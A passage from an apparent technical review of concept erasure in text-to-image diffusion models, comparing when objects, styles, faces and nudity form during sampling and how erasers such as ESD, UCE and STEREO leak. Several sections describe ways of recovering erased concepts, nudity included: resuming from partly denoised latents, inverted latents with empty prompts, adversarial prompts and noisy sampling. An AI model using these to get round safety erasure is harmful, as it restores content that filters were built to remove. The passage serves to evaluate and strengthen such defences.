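If an eraser starts late, the latent may already be biased toward the target, and the remaining steps can then complete the target even when the prompt no longer includes it. Several research groups have tested this by giving erased models a partly denoised image and counting how often the target comes back.

### How the latent completes a concept without the prompt

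Without a prompt, a perfectly trained network predicts the average of all images that could lie behind the noisy latent. Let p be the probability, given the latent, that the image shows the target. The unprompted noise prediction is then a mixture:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t)=p\,\epsilon^{+}+(1-p)\,\epsilon^{-}$$

Here $\epsilon^{+}$ is the prediction for images with the target and $\epsilon^{-}$ the prediction for images without it. A prompt that names the target raises the probability from p to $p_c$. If it changes nothing else, the guidance formula becomes

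$$\tilde\epsilon=w\,\epsilon^{+}+(1-w)\,\epsilon^{-},\qquad w=p+s\,(p_c-p)$$

The sampler moves towards images with the target when the target weight w is 1, and towards images without it when w is 0. Weights above 1 exaggerate the target, and negative weights push sampling away from it.

An eraser that gives the target's name a neutral meaning makes $p_c$ equal to p, so w = p. If Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fully learns its reversal with η = 1, then w = p − s($p_c$ − p). Both formulas keep p, which is the latent's contribution.

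For example, suppose the target appears in 1% of images without a prompt and in 99% when the prompt names it. The latent then adds its own evidence, which multiplies the odds in both cases. With a guidance weight of 7.5, the target weights are:

| Evidence in the latent | Unedited model | Neutral eraser | Reversing eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 for the target | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 1 for the target | 4.2 | 0.50 | −3.2 |
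| None | 7.4 | 0.01 | −7.3 |
| 100 to 1 against the target | 3.7 | 0.00 | −3.7 |
| 10,000 to 1 against the target | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.07 |

When the latent strongly favours the target, all three models complete the target. Reversing the prompt's effect no longer helps, because the prompt has almost no effect in this case.

### Three routes of leakage

If suppression starts too late, the latent may already be so strongly biased toward the target that the unprompted prediction completes it, as in the top row of the table and in the KSCU test that withheld the prompt for the last ten steps.

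Suppression can also stop too soon. Suppose an eraser stops when the evidence in the latent is 100 to 1 against the target. The original prompt then applies with a target weight of 3.7 and moves the latent back toward the target. The evidence must be much stronger, as in the bottom row, before the prompt has too little influence to restore the target. This would explain why, in Bandara and colleagues' test, suppressing nudity for only the first sixth of the run left more than half of the original attack success.

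An eraser that acts only through the prompt can leak at any step. With an empty prompt, w = p no matter what the eraser has done to the target's name. A longer window doesn't fix this, so the eraser also has to change the unprompted prediction.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (NeurIPS 2025) makes a related distinction between guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Guidance-based avoidance interferes with how the model steers towards a concept. Destruction-based removal makes the model less likely to produce the concept even without a prompt, which lowers p.

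Lowering p may only delay completion, as the Gaussian clusters from the theory section show. Suppose the target and its alternative are 20 standard deviations apart, and the latent lies at the centre of the target's cluster. If 1% of unprompted images show the target, a perfect model completes it about 15% of the time after 5 of 50 steps and 95% after 10. If removal makes the target ten thousand times rarer, at one image in a million, the probability after 10 steps falls to 0.2%. After 15 steps it is back to about 94%, so removal here delays completion by only about five steps.

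### Handing over after 5 or 10 steps

To measure this kind of leakage, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* runs the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, then switches to an erased model. Signal makes up 1.4% of the latent's variance after 5 steps and 3.7% after 10.

The test covers seven erasers. They include ESD, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and RECE, along with three that the earlier comparisons left out. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts, then trains the model to resist them. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to produce the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training loss on images of the target.

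The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the target object. The last column gives the recognition rate for unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Eraser | No handover | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 78.0% | – |
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
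| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

After five steps, UCE produces the target at more than half the unedited model's rate, and after ten steps, at 80% of that rate. In the paper's example images, Van Gogh's style also returns under UCE after five steps.

The two versions of ESD differ mainly after ten steps. ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention, rises by 17 percentage points between the two handovers. ESD-u, which changes the layers that process the latent, rises by only 4.4 points, slightly more than the reported variation of about three points. This fits the idea that an eraser leaks less if it also changes what the model does without the prompt.

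ESD-x does only slightly better than UCE at intermediate levels of evidence. In theory, it should do much better, because it pushes away from the target instead of just ignoring the name. One possible reason is that the researchers trained ESD for 200 updates, compared with a thousand in the original method, so the models may not have learned the full reversal.

A model that resists adversarial prompts can still leak the erased concept when it resumes from a partly denoised image. UnlearnDiffAtk, an adversarial prompt attack, recovered the target in 3.7% of attempts against STEREO and 7.2% against RECE. But STEREO leaked in 21.2% of images when it took over after ten steps, and RECE in 36.5% when it took over after five.

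Gradient ascent and Task Vector leaked least, but they also damaged unrelated concepts, so some of their apparent resistance may come from a general loss of ability. Giving these models partly denoised images of unrelated objects would show how much, because a damaged model should have trouble finishing those too.

When an eraser is active throughout, a handover happens only if someone arranges it. When an eraser starts after ten steps, a handover happens in every image. The table therefore gives a rough estimate of how much a late start weakens erasure. Leaving UCE off for the first fifth of the run would raise its failure rate for these objects from 4.4% to about 62%.

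### Larger handovers and a model trained without the concept

Handing over the partly denoised image later should make it easier for any model to complete, including one that never learned the concept. In *Unlearning or Concealment?*, Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) call this handover partial diffusion and vary how much of a 100-step run comes before it, from almost none to 55%. They tested the erasers ESD, Ablating Concepts, SDD and SafeGen on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

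In the paper's examples, Van Gogh's style returned under ESD-x after a quarter of the run, as did a fantasy artist's style under Ablating Concepts. Nudity returned under ESD-u after just under 9% of the run. SafeGen also failed in some examples, although it edits self-attention, which doesn't take the prompt as input. So an eraser can edit the visual layers and still leave the model able to complete the target. For SDD, the paper's text reports leakage after 1% of the run, but the caption for the same images reports successful erasure.

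To measure leakage, Sen Sharma and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the original model's images from the erased model's, then apply it to the images from the handover test. A second score compares image features. For ESD on three prompts about nudity, the classifier score ranges from 0.62 to 0.85, which they interpret as concealment rather than erasure. But each score averages over handovers of different lengths, so it can't show when leakage begins. The printed formula for the classifier score also has the opposite direction from the one they use to interpret their tables.

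In their most useful experiment, a control, they fine-tuned two copies of Stable Diffusion on flower pictures but left desert roses out of the data for one copy. When the copy trained without desert roses took over before 55% of the run, it produced more abstract images. When it took over at about 55% or later, it completed the desert rose. At that point, about t = 450, signal makes up roughly a third of the variance, and the model can finish the flower mainly by sharpening what is already in the image.

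This result roughly limits how late a handover can happen and still be a meaningful test. An erased model that completes the target from an image handed over after 55% of the run may be doing no more than this control did. That explanation is less plausible for handovers after 10% or 20%. However, the limit is based on a single flower, and the control is imperfect because Stable Diffusion's original training data may have included desert roses.

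### Latents that contain the target from step 0

A latent can contain information about the target before sampling begins. Image-editing software often uses inversion, which runs a deterministic sampler backwards from a finished picture to a latent that looks like noise but can regenerate the picture. If the picture shows the target, even an eraser that starts at step 0 may not prevent the target from being regenerated.

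*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ESD, UCE and Receler, an eraser that trains against adversarial prompts. The targets were ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and an object detector counted how often each one appeared. When prompted for a target, the unedited model produced it in 96.1% of images.

| Starting point | Prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
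| Random noise | Target's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Random noise | Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Random noise | Text vector learned from pictures | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent inverted with the unedited model | Empty | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent inverted with the erased model | Empty | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler resists adversarial prompts but does little to stop an inverted latent from restoring the target. With latents from the erased model, the empty prompt brings the target back more often than any other prompt, including the target's own name. The name activates the eraser, but the empty prompt does not, so the latent determines the outcome. This is the clearest evidence that the target can return through the unprompted prediction.

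UCE gives nearly the same result whichever model performs the inversion. This makes sense if UCE's edit hardly changes the model's predictions without a prompt. ESD's rate is much lower when the latents come from the unedited model, which suggests that ESD's training did change those predictions.

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE, that acts at a single step. At t = 781, after ten of 50 updates, it uses cross-attention maps to locate the target and replaces that part of the latent with new random noise. The erased model then continues from the altered latent. With latents inverted by the erased model and an empty prompt, the share of images with the target fell as follows:

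| Eraser | Without IRECE | With IRECE | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9% | 35.1% | 57.8 |
| Receler | 94.4% | 42.2% | 52.2 |
| UCE | 94.9% | 54.4% | 40.5 |

IRECE addresses the cause of the leak by removing the evidence from the latent instead of changing the prompt. It does this at t = 781, when 40 steps remain to fill the patch. Signal makes up only about 4% of the variance at that point, so a patch of pure noise has nearly the same noise level as its surroundings. The same patch would fit less well halfway through sampling, when the signal is much stronger.

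The defence doesn't stop all the leakage, as all three erasers still produce the target more often than they do from random noise with an ordinary prompt. Some of the target may lie outside the replaced area, and the surroundings may also suggest what belongs in the gap. In the example images, airplanes, ships and birds mostly disappear, while cats, dogs and cars usually turn into something else.

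### Does completion show that the model still knows the concept?

The obvious objection is that a resumed image already contains the concept. A good denoiser should restore whatever is in a noisy picture, even if it could not generate the concept from scratch, so completion could simply mean that the model can still denoise.

The objection is strong for inversion, because the latent holds enough information to rebuild a whole picture. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, therefore test both whether the model can rebuild the picture and how plausible the recovered starting noise is. If a model has really lost a concept, rebuilding a picture of it should require starting noise that ordinary Gaussian sampling would almost never produce.

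They compare pictures of the erased concept, E, with ordinary photographs, R, using the ratio

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E,N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(R,N)}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much one distribution has to shift to match another. Here it compares the likelihoods of the recovered starting noises with those of true Gaussian noise, N. A ratio near 1 means the erased concept is about as plausible under the model as ordinary pictures. Successful erasure should give a much higher ratio.

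Across nine erasers and six concepts, the highest ratio was 2.49, for ESD and parachutes. Many erasers scored close to the unedited model, and some scored below 1. Rusanovsky and colleagues found at least ten distinct starting noises for each picture they tried.

They also tested whether inversion is powerful enough to rebuild any picture, by cutting a picture of a church into small patches and shuffling them. A model with churches erased rebuilt the scrambled picture only poorly, and the noise recovered from it was less likely than the noise recovered from the intact picture. The test therefore depends on a picture's content. But because the model could partly rebuild even a scrambled picture, reconstruction alone is weak evidence that a model retains a concept.

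The short handovers answer the objection better. After five steps, nearly 99% of the latent's variance is still noise, so the erased model has to supply most of the image. The latent also doesn't determine the result by itself, since after ten steps the model erased with UCE completes the target in 62.1% of images and the one erased with Task Vector in 6.1%. Damage to the Task Vector model's other abilities could explain part of this difference, but probably not all, because its recognition rate for unrelated concepts is still 60.4%.

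The objection applies differently when a test hides part of a finished picture and has the erased model fill the gap. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, the hidden square covers about a fifth of the picture. A classifier that sees the whole result recognises the target in at least 61.7% of images for every eraser, partly because most of the original object may still be visible. As a control, the researchers measured CLIP similarity only inside the square. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9 and STEREO 22.7. Task Vector was close to UCE here, although it did far better than UCE in the handover test.

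Another test avoids the objection by giving the erased model no picture. It starts from random noise with an ordinary prompt and adds noise after each denoising step, which lets the latent leave the path the eraser steered it onto. For each prompt, CLIP selects the best match from 24 versions generated with different amounts of added noise. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target in the selected image, alongside results from a standard sampler that also adds noise.

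| Eraser | Standard noisy sampler | Best of 24 with extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 20.4% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 13.0% | 27.7% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 21.9% |

The corresponding best-of-24 rates were 13.0% for RECE, 11.0% for Task Vector, 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. With the paper's usual deterministic sampler, the rates for ESD and UCE are close to zero, so most of the increase for UCE and ESD-x comes from using an ordinary noisy sampler. The rest may come from the extra noise or from choosing the best of 24 images.

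These results are the strongest evidence that ESD and UCE leave information about the target concept in the model, because the noise contains none. The paper's theoretical argument that the probability of recovering the concept is above zero adds little, because it rests on the assumption that the model retains some trace of the concept.

The published version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* also steers sampling with a small classifier that recognises the target in noisy latents. This recovered traces of the target from models that had resisted other tests. But part of the objection still applies, because the classifier has learned what the target looks like and the erased model may only be turning its signal into a realistic picture.

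A more decisive test would train a model from scratch without the target and give it the same latents after 5 and 10 steps. If that model completed the target as often as UCE does, we could infer little from completion about what UCE leaves behind. Such training takes a lot of compute for a large model but is feasible for a small one. For existing erasers, *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that runs twelve methods under common conditions and accepts new metrics. Researchers could use it to compare the methods on latents handed over at every fifth step, with unrelated concepts as a control for general damage.

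## Objects, identities, styles and unsafe content compared

How much an eraser leaks when it starts late depends on when its target concept settles. The evidence conflicts on when styles do. When Görgün, Sammani and colleagues added concepts by changing the prompt, styles were among the first to become fixed. Bandara and colleagues found that the prompt keeps contributing to styles for longer than to objects or unsafe content. Zhang and colleagues removed styles with their method, KSCU, by training only on the second half of the sampling steps.

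| Target | Prompt insertion | Concept energy in SD 1.4 | KSCU's training window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | Among the first to lock in | Half used after 29% of the run, 90% after 75% | Last 50% |
| Objects | Varies strongly with the scene | Half after 21%, 90% after 60% | Last 70% |
| People | Age and gender lock in midway, accessories later | Not measured | Last 20%, later changed to 70% |
| Unsafe content | Not tested | Half after 14%, 90% after 45% | Last 70% |

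The change in the last column comes from a revised version of the KSCU paper, in which training starts at step 15 of 50 for every kind of target except styles.

The three columns measure different things. Insertion shows how late a new prompt can still add the concept. Energy shows how strongly the concept's words act on the network at each step when they are in the prompt from the start. A training window shows only that training on those steps was enough with a particular loss and set of layers.

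### Why a style can't be a single choice

These differences don't fully explain the conflict. If a style were a single choice, such as sketch or photograph, insertion and energy should still give the same order. Gaussian clusters show why. Suppose the concept and its alternative are d standard deviations apart in the clean data. With a perfect network, the noise predictions for the concept prompt c and the base prompt b differ by

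$$\|\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,b)\|=(P_c-P_b)\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\;d$$

Here $P_c$ and $P_b$ are the probabilities that the image shows the concept, given the latent and the respective prompt. Once the latent clearly contains the concept, both probabilities are close to 1, so the prompt makes almost no difference.

The table uses the odds from the earlier glasses example (10% with the base prompt, 99% with the concept prompt). It again assumes 50 steps, with the latent at the centre of a cluster.

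| Distance d | Half of the prompt's signal used | 90% used | Insertion fails more often than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Step 3 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
| 5 | Step 15 | Step 24 | Step 28 |

When a choice is between distant alternatives, it is settled early, and the model also stops using the prompt for it early. Styles are settled early too, but the model keeps using the prompt for them, so they can't be described as a single choice. The match is only approximate, because the calculation ignores guidance and Bandara and colleagues measured cross-attention outputs, not noise predictions. Both groups found their conflicting orders in SDXL, so a difference between models doesn't explain the conflict either.

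A more plausible explanation is that a style combines several choices. The medium and palette may settle early, which is enough for a vision-language model to call the image a sketch, while the prompt continues to shape the brushwork. Bandara and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The five most active attention heads carry 18% of the signal for styles, compared with 23% for unsafe content, so the style signal is more widely spread. The set of active components also shrinks most slowly for styles. But the explanation remains untested because nobody has measured insertion and energy on the same list of styles.

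### Late training windows partly protect image quality

KSCU's late window says little about when styles form, because its developers also chose late steps to avoid damaging the image. The revised paper compares early and late training directly, using Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) on nudity:

| Steps trained | Nudity removed | UnlearnDiffAtk attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.2% | 73.7% | 15.4 |
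| Last 70% | 85.9% | 80.9% | 15.2 |
| First 70% | 90.4% | 57.7% | 69.7 |

Training on the early steps erased nudity slightly better than training on the late steps and made the model much more resistant to attacks, but it ruined ordinary images. The late window is therefore a compromise between erasure and image quality.

The same paper found that ANT removed 99.9% of nudity but only 44.1% of object classes and 14.5% of styles. KSCU removed all the styles it was tested on, so the result depends heavily on the method. KSCU may do better on styles because it changes cross-attention for them, and changes to keys and values apply from the first step, while ANT deliberately leaves the early steps alone. If styles settle early, ANT would preserve them. But this doesn't explain why ANT removes almost all nudity, which draws on the prompt even earlier than styles do. ANT's settings may suit nudity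 better, since Zhang and colleagues used the settings each method's developers had published.

### Studies use "style" for different things

Görgün and colleagues tested only sketch, painting and realistic styles, with no named artists. Half of the styles Bandara and colleagues listed are painters, from Rembrandt to Dalí, and half are media, such as watercolour and pixel art. They report only the average across these styles, so timing could be quite different for painters and media. KSCU's ten styles include Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, as well as Impressionism, pastel and pencil drawing.

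Timing can differ even between two painters' styles. In *ProSpect*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a prompt that named either Monet or Picasso, then left the name out for part of the run, leaving only "a painting". They number the 1,000 steps from the start of sampling.

| Name left out during | Monet | Picasso |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the run | Content changes, style remains | Style disappears |
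| 50–80% of the run | Brushstrokes disappear | Little change |

Picasso's style depends heavily on large, distorted shapes, which have to form early in sampling, while Monet's depends more on small strokes that the model can add later. The evidence for this is a few example images, but averaging results across styles would hide such differences.

The revised KSCU paper offers a way to make the difference precise. It treats the denoiser as a Wiener filter, which suppresses each spatial frequency according to how much of it is noise. If S is the power of one frequency in the clean latent, relative to the noise, the filter passes the fraction

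$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t S}{\bar\alpha_t S+1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

On Stable Diffusion's schedule, a strong component with S = 20 passes the halfway point near t = 770, after less than a quarter of the run. A component with S = 1 passes it near t = 355, and a weak one with S = 0.1 passes it near t = 90. A palette spread over the whole picture is a strong, low-frequency component, while fine brushwork is a weak, high-frequency one.

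Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that an eraser should act late in sampling, because they assume that high-frequency details define the target. That assumption fits Monet's brushstrokes but not Picasso's shapes, and it isn't obviously true of objects or people.

Results also depend on the model used to check whether a concept has been removed. Styles were the hardest concepts to remove in Bandara and colleagues' test, which used CLIP. On UnlearnCanvas, which uses a classifier trained to recognise the styles, both KSCU and ESD removed styles more completely than objects. The classifier may no longer label an image as a Van Gogh even though CLIP still scores it as similar to his work.

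### Finding a window for each replacement

Mola and colleagues developed SPARE, and they look for a separate window for each pair of target and replacement instead of grouping concepts into categories. SPARE trains a small adapter so that the model's prediction for the target's name matches the original model's prediction for the replacement. A second loss keeps the predictions for other concepts unchanged. The standard version draws timesteps evenly from the whole range, while the targeted version draws them only from the window.

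Mola and colleagues find the window by switching the prompt from one concept to the other at different timesteps. A switch above the window's upper timestep is early enough that the first concept doesn't appear in the image at all, while a switch below the lower timestep is too late to change the concept. The window is therefore the range of timesteps in which sampling determines which of the two concepts the image shows.

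Their examples show how much this range can vary. In a 30-step run, the prompt "green apple" fixed the apple's colour within 5 steps, and switching to "red apple" after that had no effect. But switching the prompt halfway through could still turn a fox into a dog.

How early a concept forms may depend on how much of the latent has to change. This fits the apple and fox examples better than a simple coarse-to-fine account, which might put the object first and its colour later. Turning a green apple red changes the average colour of a large area, while a fox and a dog have similar bodies and differ mostly in smaller features. Li and Chen's experiments also placed a car's colour in the first tenth of sampling. The apple and the fox are only one example of each kind, so they can't establish a rule.

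The search is difficult to automate because someone has to judge which of the two concepts each image shows. Mola and colleagues found CLIP unreliable for some pairs. They also tried comparing the two prompts' attention maps, but most objects were near the centre of the image, so the maps looked too similar.

### Seven style replacements

Mola and colleagues tested the effect of the window on seven styles from UnlearnCanvas. They trained each model for only 50 updates and measured how often a classifier still recognised the old style, so a lower rate is better.

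| Replacement | Late (t = 600–0) | Early (t = 1,000–400) | All timesteps | Chosen window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist Sketch → Bricks | 82% | 50% | 38% | 42% |
| Bricks → Byzantine | 2% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Cartoon → Cold Warm | 100% | 66% | 88% | 72% |
| Color Fantasy → Comic Etch | 26% | 76% | 34% | 32% |
| Comic Etch → Crayon | 60% | 72% | 34% | 46% |
| Cubism → Dadaism | 42% | 56% | 44% | 20% |
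| Picasso → Cartoon | 0% | 52% | 22% | 4% |
| Average | 45% | 55% | 37% | 31% |

Late training works better than early training for five of the seven pairs. That is weak evidence for a general rule, since a fair coin would give at least five heads in seven tosses 23% of the time. All the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 images per score and a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The differences for Comic Etch and Cubism are too small to be much evidence either way. Without them, late training is better for three pairs and early training for two.

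The two windows also overlap between t = 600 and t = 400, so the comparison is less stark than "late" and "early" suggest.

But the variation between pairs is too large to dismiss. Late training removed Picasso's style completely but had no effect on Cartoon. Mola and colleagues also report that late training does worst whenever early training beats training on all timesteps, but early training did so for only one pair, Cartoon and Cold Warm.

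The result for Picasso seems to contradict *ProSpect*, in which his style depended on the first half of the run. But the two tests differ in the same way as the columns of the first table. Leaving his name out of the prompt shows when the prompt has to supply the style, whereas training at late timesteps can also change what the model does earlier. The replacements differ too, since SPARE turns Picasso into Cartoon, while in *ProSpect* the model can produce any kind of painting.

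The choice of window may mainly affect the speed of training. In a separate test with 500 updates, SPARE's removal rate averaged 98.4% across ten styles with its ordinary dense adapter, and 100% with an adapter that changed half as many weights. Mola and colleagues don't report this test with restricted windows. The scores after 50 updates therefore show which timesteps give the fastest start, but slower windows might catch up with more training.

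### Similar faces change later than different ones

SPARE's four celebrity tests come closest to separating the effect of distance from that of category, because all the targets and replacements are faces. The scores are CLIP similarities to the target's name after 100 updates, and lower is better.

| Replacement | Chosen window (t) | Sampling elapsed | Before erasure | All timesteps | Chosen window |
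|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelina Jolie → Vin Diesel | 900–300 | 10–70% | 0.3221 | 0.3118 | 0.3037 |
| George W. Bush → Michael Jackson | 850–300 | 15–70% | 0.3186 | 0.2379 | 0.2335 |
| Colin Powell → Barack Obama | 650–100 | 35–90% | 0.3456 | 0.2731 | 0.2642 |
| Angelina Jolie → Jennifer Lopez | 600–100 | 40–90% | 0.3221 | 0.3048 | 0.3025 |

The window for replacing Jolie starts 300 timesteps earlier when the replacement is Diesel than when it is Lopez. Mola and colleagues attribute this to similarity, since Lopez's face has much the same basic structure as Jolie's, while replacing Jolie with Diesel changes the whole image. Switching to Diesel also replaces a woman with a man, and Li and Chen saw gender change between about t = 800 and 840.

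Restricting training to the window improves every score, but only slightly. At a later checkpoint, the advantage is below 0.002 for three of the four pairs. CLIP similarity to a name is a crude test of identity, and a face-recognition model would measure it better. The differences between the windows are therefore more informative than the scores.

Training only in the late window, between t = 650 and t = 100, seems to limit side effects. In the example images, training on all timesteps turned Powell into Obama but also changed the pose, the size of the face and the colours. These stayed closer to the original with the late window, which suggests that it changes the earliest steps less than training on all timesteps does.

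The Gaussian clusters explain the order of the windows but not their length. If a choice is well under way once the noised means are two standard deviations apart, a window that opens at t = 900 corresponds to a distance of about 17 between the means before noise is added, and one that opens at t = 600 to a distance of about 5. At a distance of 17, even a prompt with odds of 99 to 1 should fail to change the face after about t = 815, but the actual window stays open until t = 300. Guidance may keep the choice open longer, or the judge may have responded to smaller details of the face that were still changing.

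### Older evidence from personalization

Personalization teaches a model a new subject, such as a particular person or pet, from a few pictures. In Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OMG*, the aim was to put several such people in one image. Their method first uses SDXL to generate a scene with an ordinary man and woman, and marks where each one is. It then runs sampling again from the same noise and, from a chosen step, blends in predictions from a separate model for each person:

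$$z_{t-1}=(1-M)\,z'_{t-1}+\sum_i M_i\,C^i_{t-1}$$

Here $z'$ is the result for the ordinary scene, $C^i$ is the result from the model for person $i$, $M_i$ marks that person's area, and $M$ covers all these areas.

Kong and colleagues got the best results by starting after about 15 of 50 steps (step 35 in their numbering, which counts down from 50). Starting earlier caused layout conflicts and mismatched lighting, while starting much later lost the person's identity. They conclude that the layout forms before identity.

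That fits the faces in SPARE, since turning an ordinary man into a particular man is a fairly small change. But the starting step is based on example images, and the method copies attention maps from the first run to keep the layout fixed. It therefore shows when an identity can be added to a fixed scene, which may be later than when an identity forms in ordinary sampling.

*ProSpect* found something similar for objects. It divides sampling into ten stages and learns a separate word vector for each from a single picture:

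$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,p_i)\|^2$$

where $p_i$ is the vector for the stage that contains t. To put a particular barn in a jungle, Zhang, Dong and colleagues use the plain prompt "in the jungle" for the first two stages and add the learned vectors only for the other eight. The model can therefore reproduce the barn without having its learned description during the first fifth of the run.

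They summarise the order as layout, then content, then material and style. Their tests with a sphere support part of this. Adding "yarn" in the first fifth of the run changed the background but not the sphere, while adding it between 40% and 80% gave the sphere a distinct texture. Colour was sensitive only at certain stages, and they place overall colour near the start. A style defined mainly by its palette would then form early, along with layout, which again suggests that styles do not all form at the same stage.

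A broader comparison used 30 pairs of attributes and objects, ten each for material, style and layout. Changing a single stage often had little effect, so the researchers strengthened each change until other attributes began to change too. Their chart of attributes by stage therefore shows where a strong change works with the fewest side effects, rather than insertion success.

### Nudity forms early but stays changeable

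Unsafe content is the loosest of the four categories, because its members have little in common visually. Most evidence on timing concerns nudity alone.

In the revised KSCU paper, Zhang and colleagues used the prompt "naked woman" for the first few steps, then continued without any prompt. The model could still produce explicit nudity after only 5 of 50 steps with the prompt. NudeNet's score continued to rise after the prompt was removed.

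Both KSCU and Concept Corrector can remove most nudity even when they start after the first five steps. Without a prompt, nothing pushes the latent away from nudity, so a slight bias can grow.

The training windows used by *TRCE*, KSCU and Gong and colleagues overlap more than the methods' descriptions suggest, and all three include the range from t = 700 to 500. This range contains the five steps whose removal sharply weakened KSCU, but the methods differ too much for the overlap alone to identify a critical period.

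### Does distance predict timing better than category?

The celebrity pairs suggest that it does, and so do the seven styles, whose best windows differ widely within a single category. In both tests, however, Mola and colleagues either judged similarity by eye or didn't measure it.

They did measure distance in another experiment, where they replaced "gas pump" with each of nine other classes. They calculated the FID between real pictures of gas pumps and real pictures of each replacement, then counted how many generated images a classifier still recognised as gas pumps.

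| Replacement | FID from gas pump | Still gas pumps after 200 updates | After 500 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 192 | 30% | 0% |
| Cassette player | 200 | 16% | 2% |
| Church | 211 | 46% | 0% |
| Parachute | 212 | 88% | 4% |
| French horn | 218 | 28% | 0% |
| Golf ball | 220 | 94% | 8% |
| English springer | 227 | 86% | 4% |
| Tench | 229 | 72% | 26% |
| Chainsaw | 347 | 78% | 42% |

Closer replacements generally took less training. The rank correlation between distance and the share of gas pumps remaining is about 0.5 after 200 updates and 0.8 after 500. But the results for churches and parachutes differ by 42 percentage points after 200 updates, even though the two are almost equally far from gas pumps. More importantly, the experiment measures how quickly training works, not when during sampling an image takes on one class rather than the other. A replacement could be quick to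 learn and still need early timesteps.

Distance can't be the only factor. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, the prompt has to add a horse to a living room earlier than a cat, though both change a similar amount of the picture. In the Gaussian example with clusters 5 apart, a prompt that makes the concept 99 times as likely as its absence can still add it until about step 28 of 50, but one that makes it only three times as likely can do so only until about step 15. How well a concept suits the scene can therefore matter as much as distance.

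A direct test would pair several targets from each category with both close and distant replacements. For example, Monet could be replaced with another Impressionist or a pencil sketch, and Jolie with Lopez or a teapot. Researchers would find the window for each pair by switching prompts, measure the distance between the two concepts in the model's latent space, and record how often each prompt produces its concept in that scene. If distance and likelihood predict the windows, knowing the category should add little. If the category still improves the prediction, the timing of styles or faces depends on something the cluster model leaves out.
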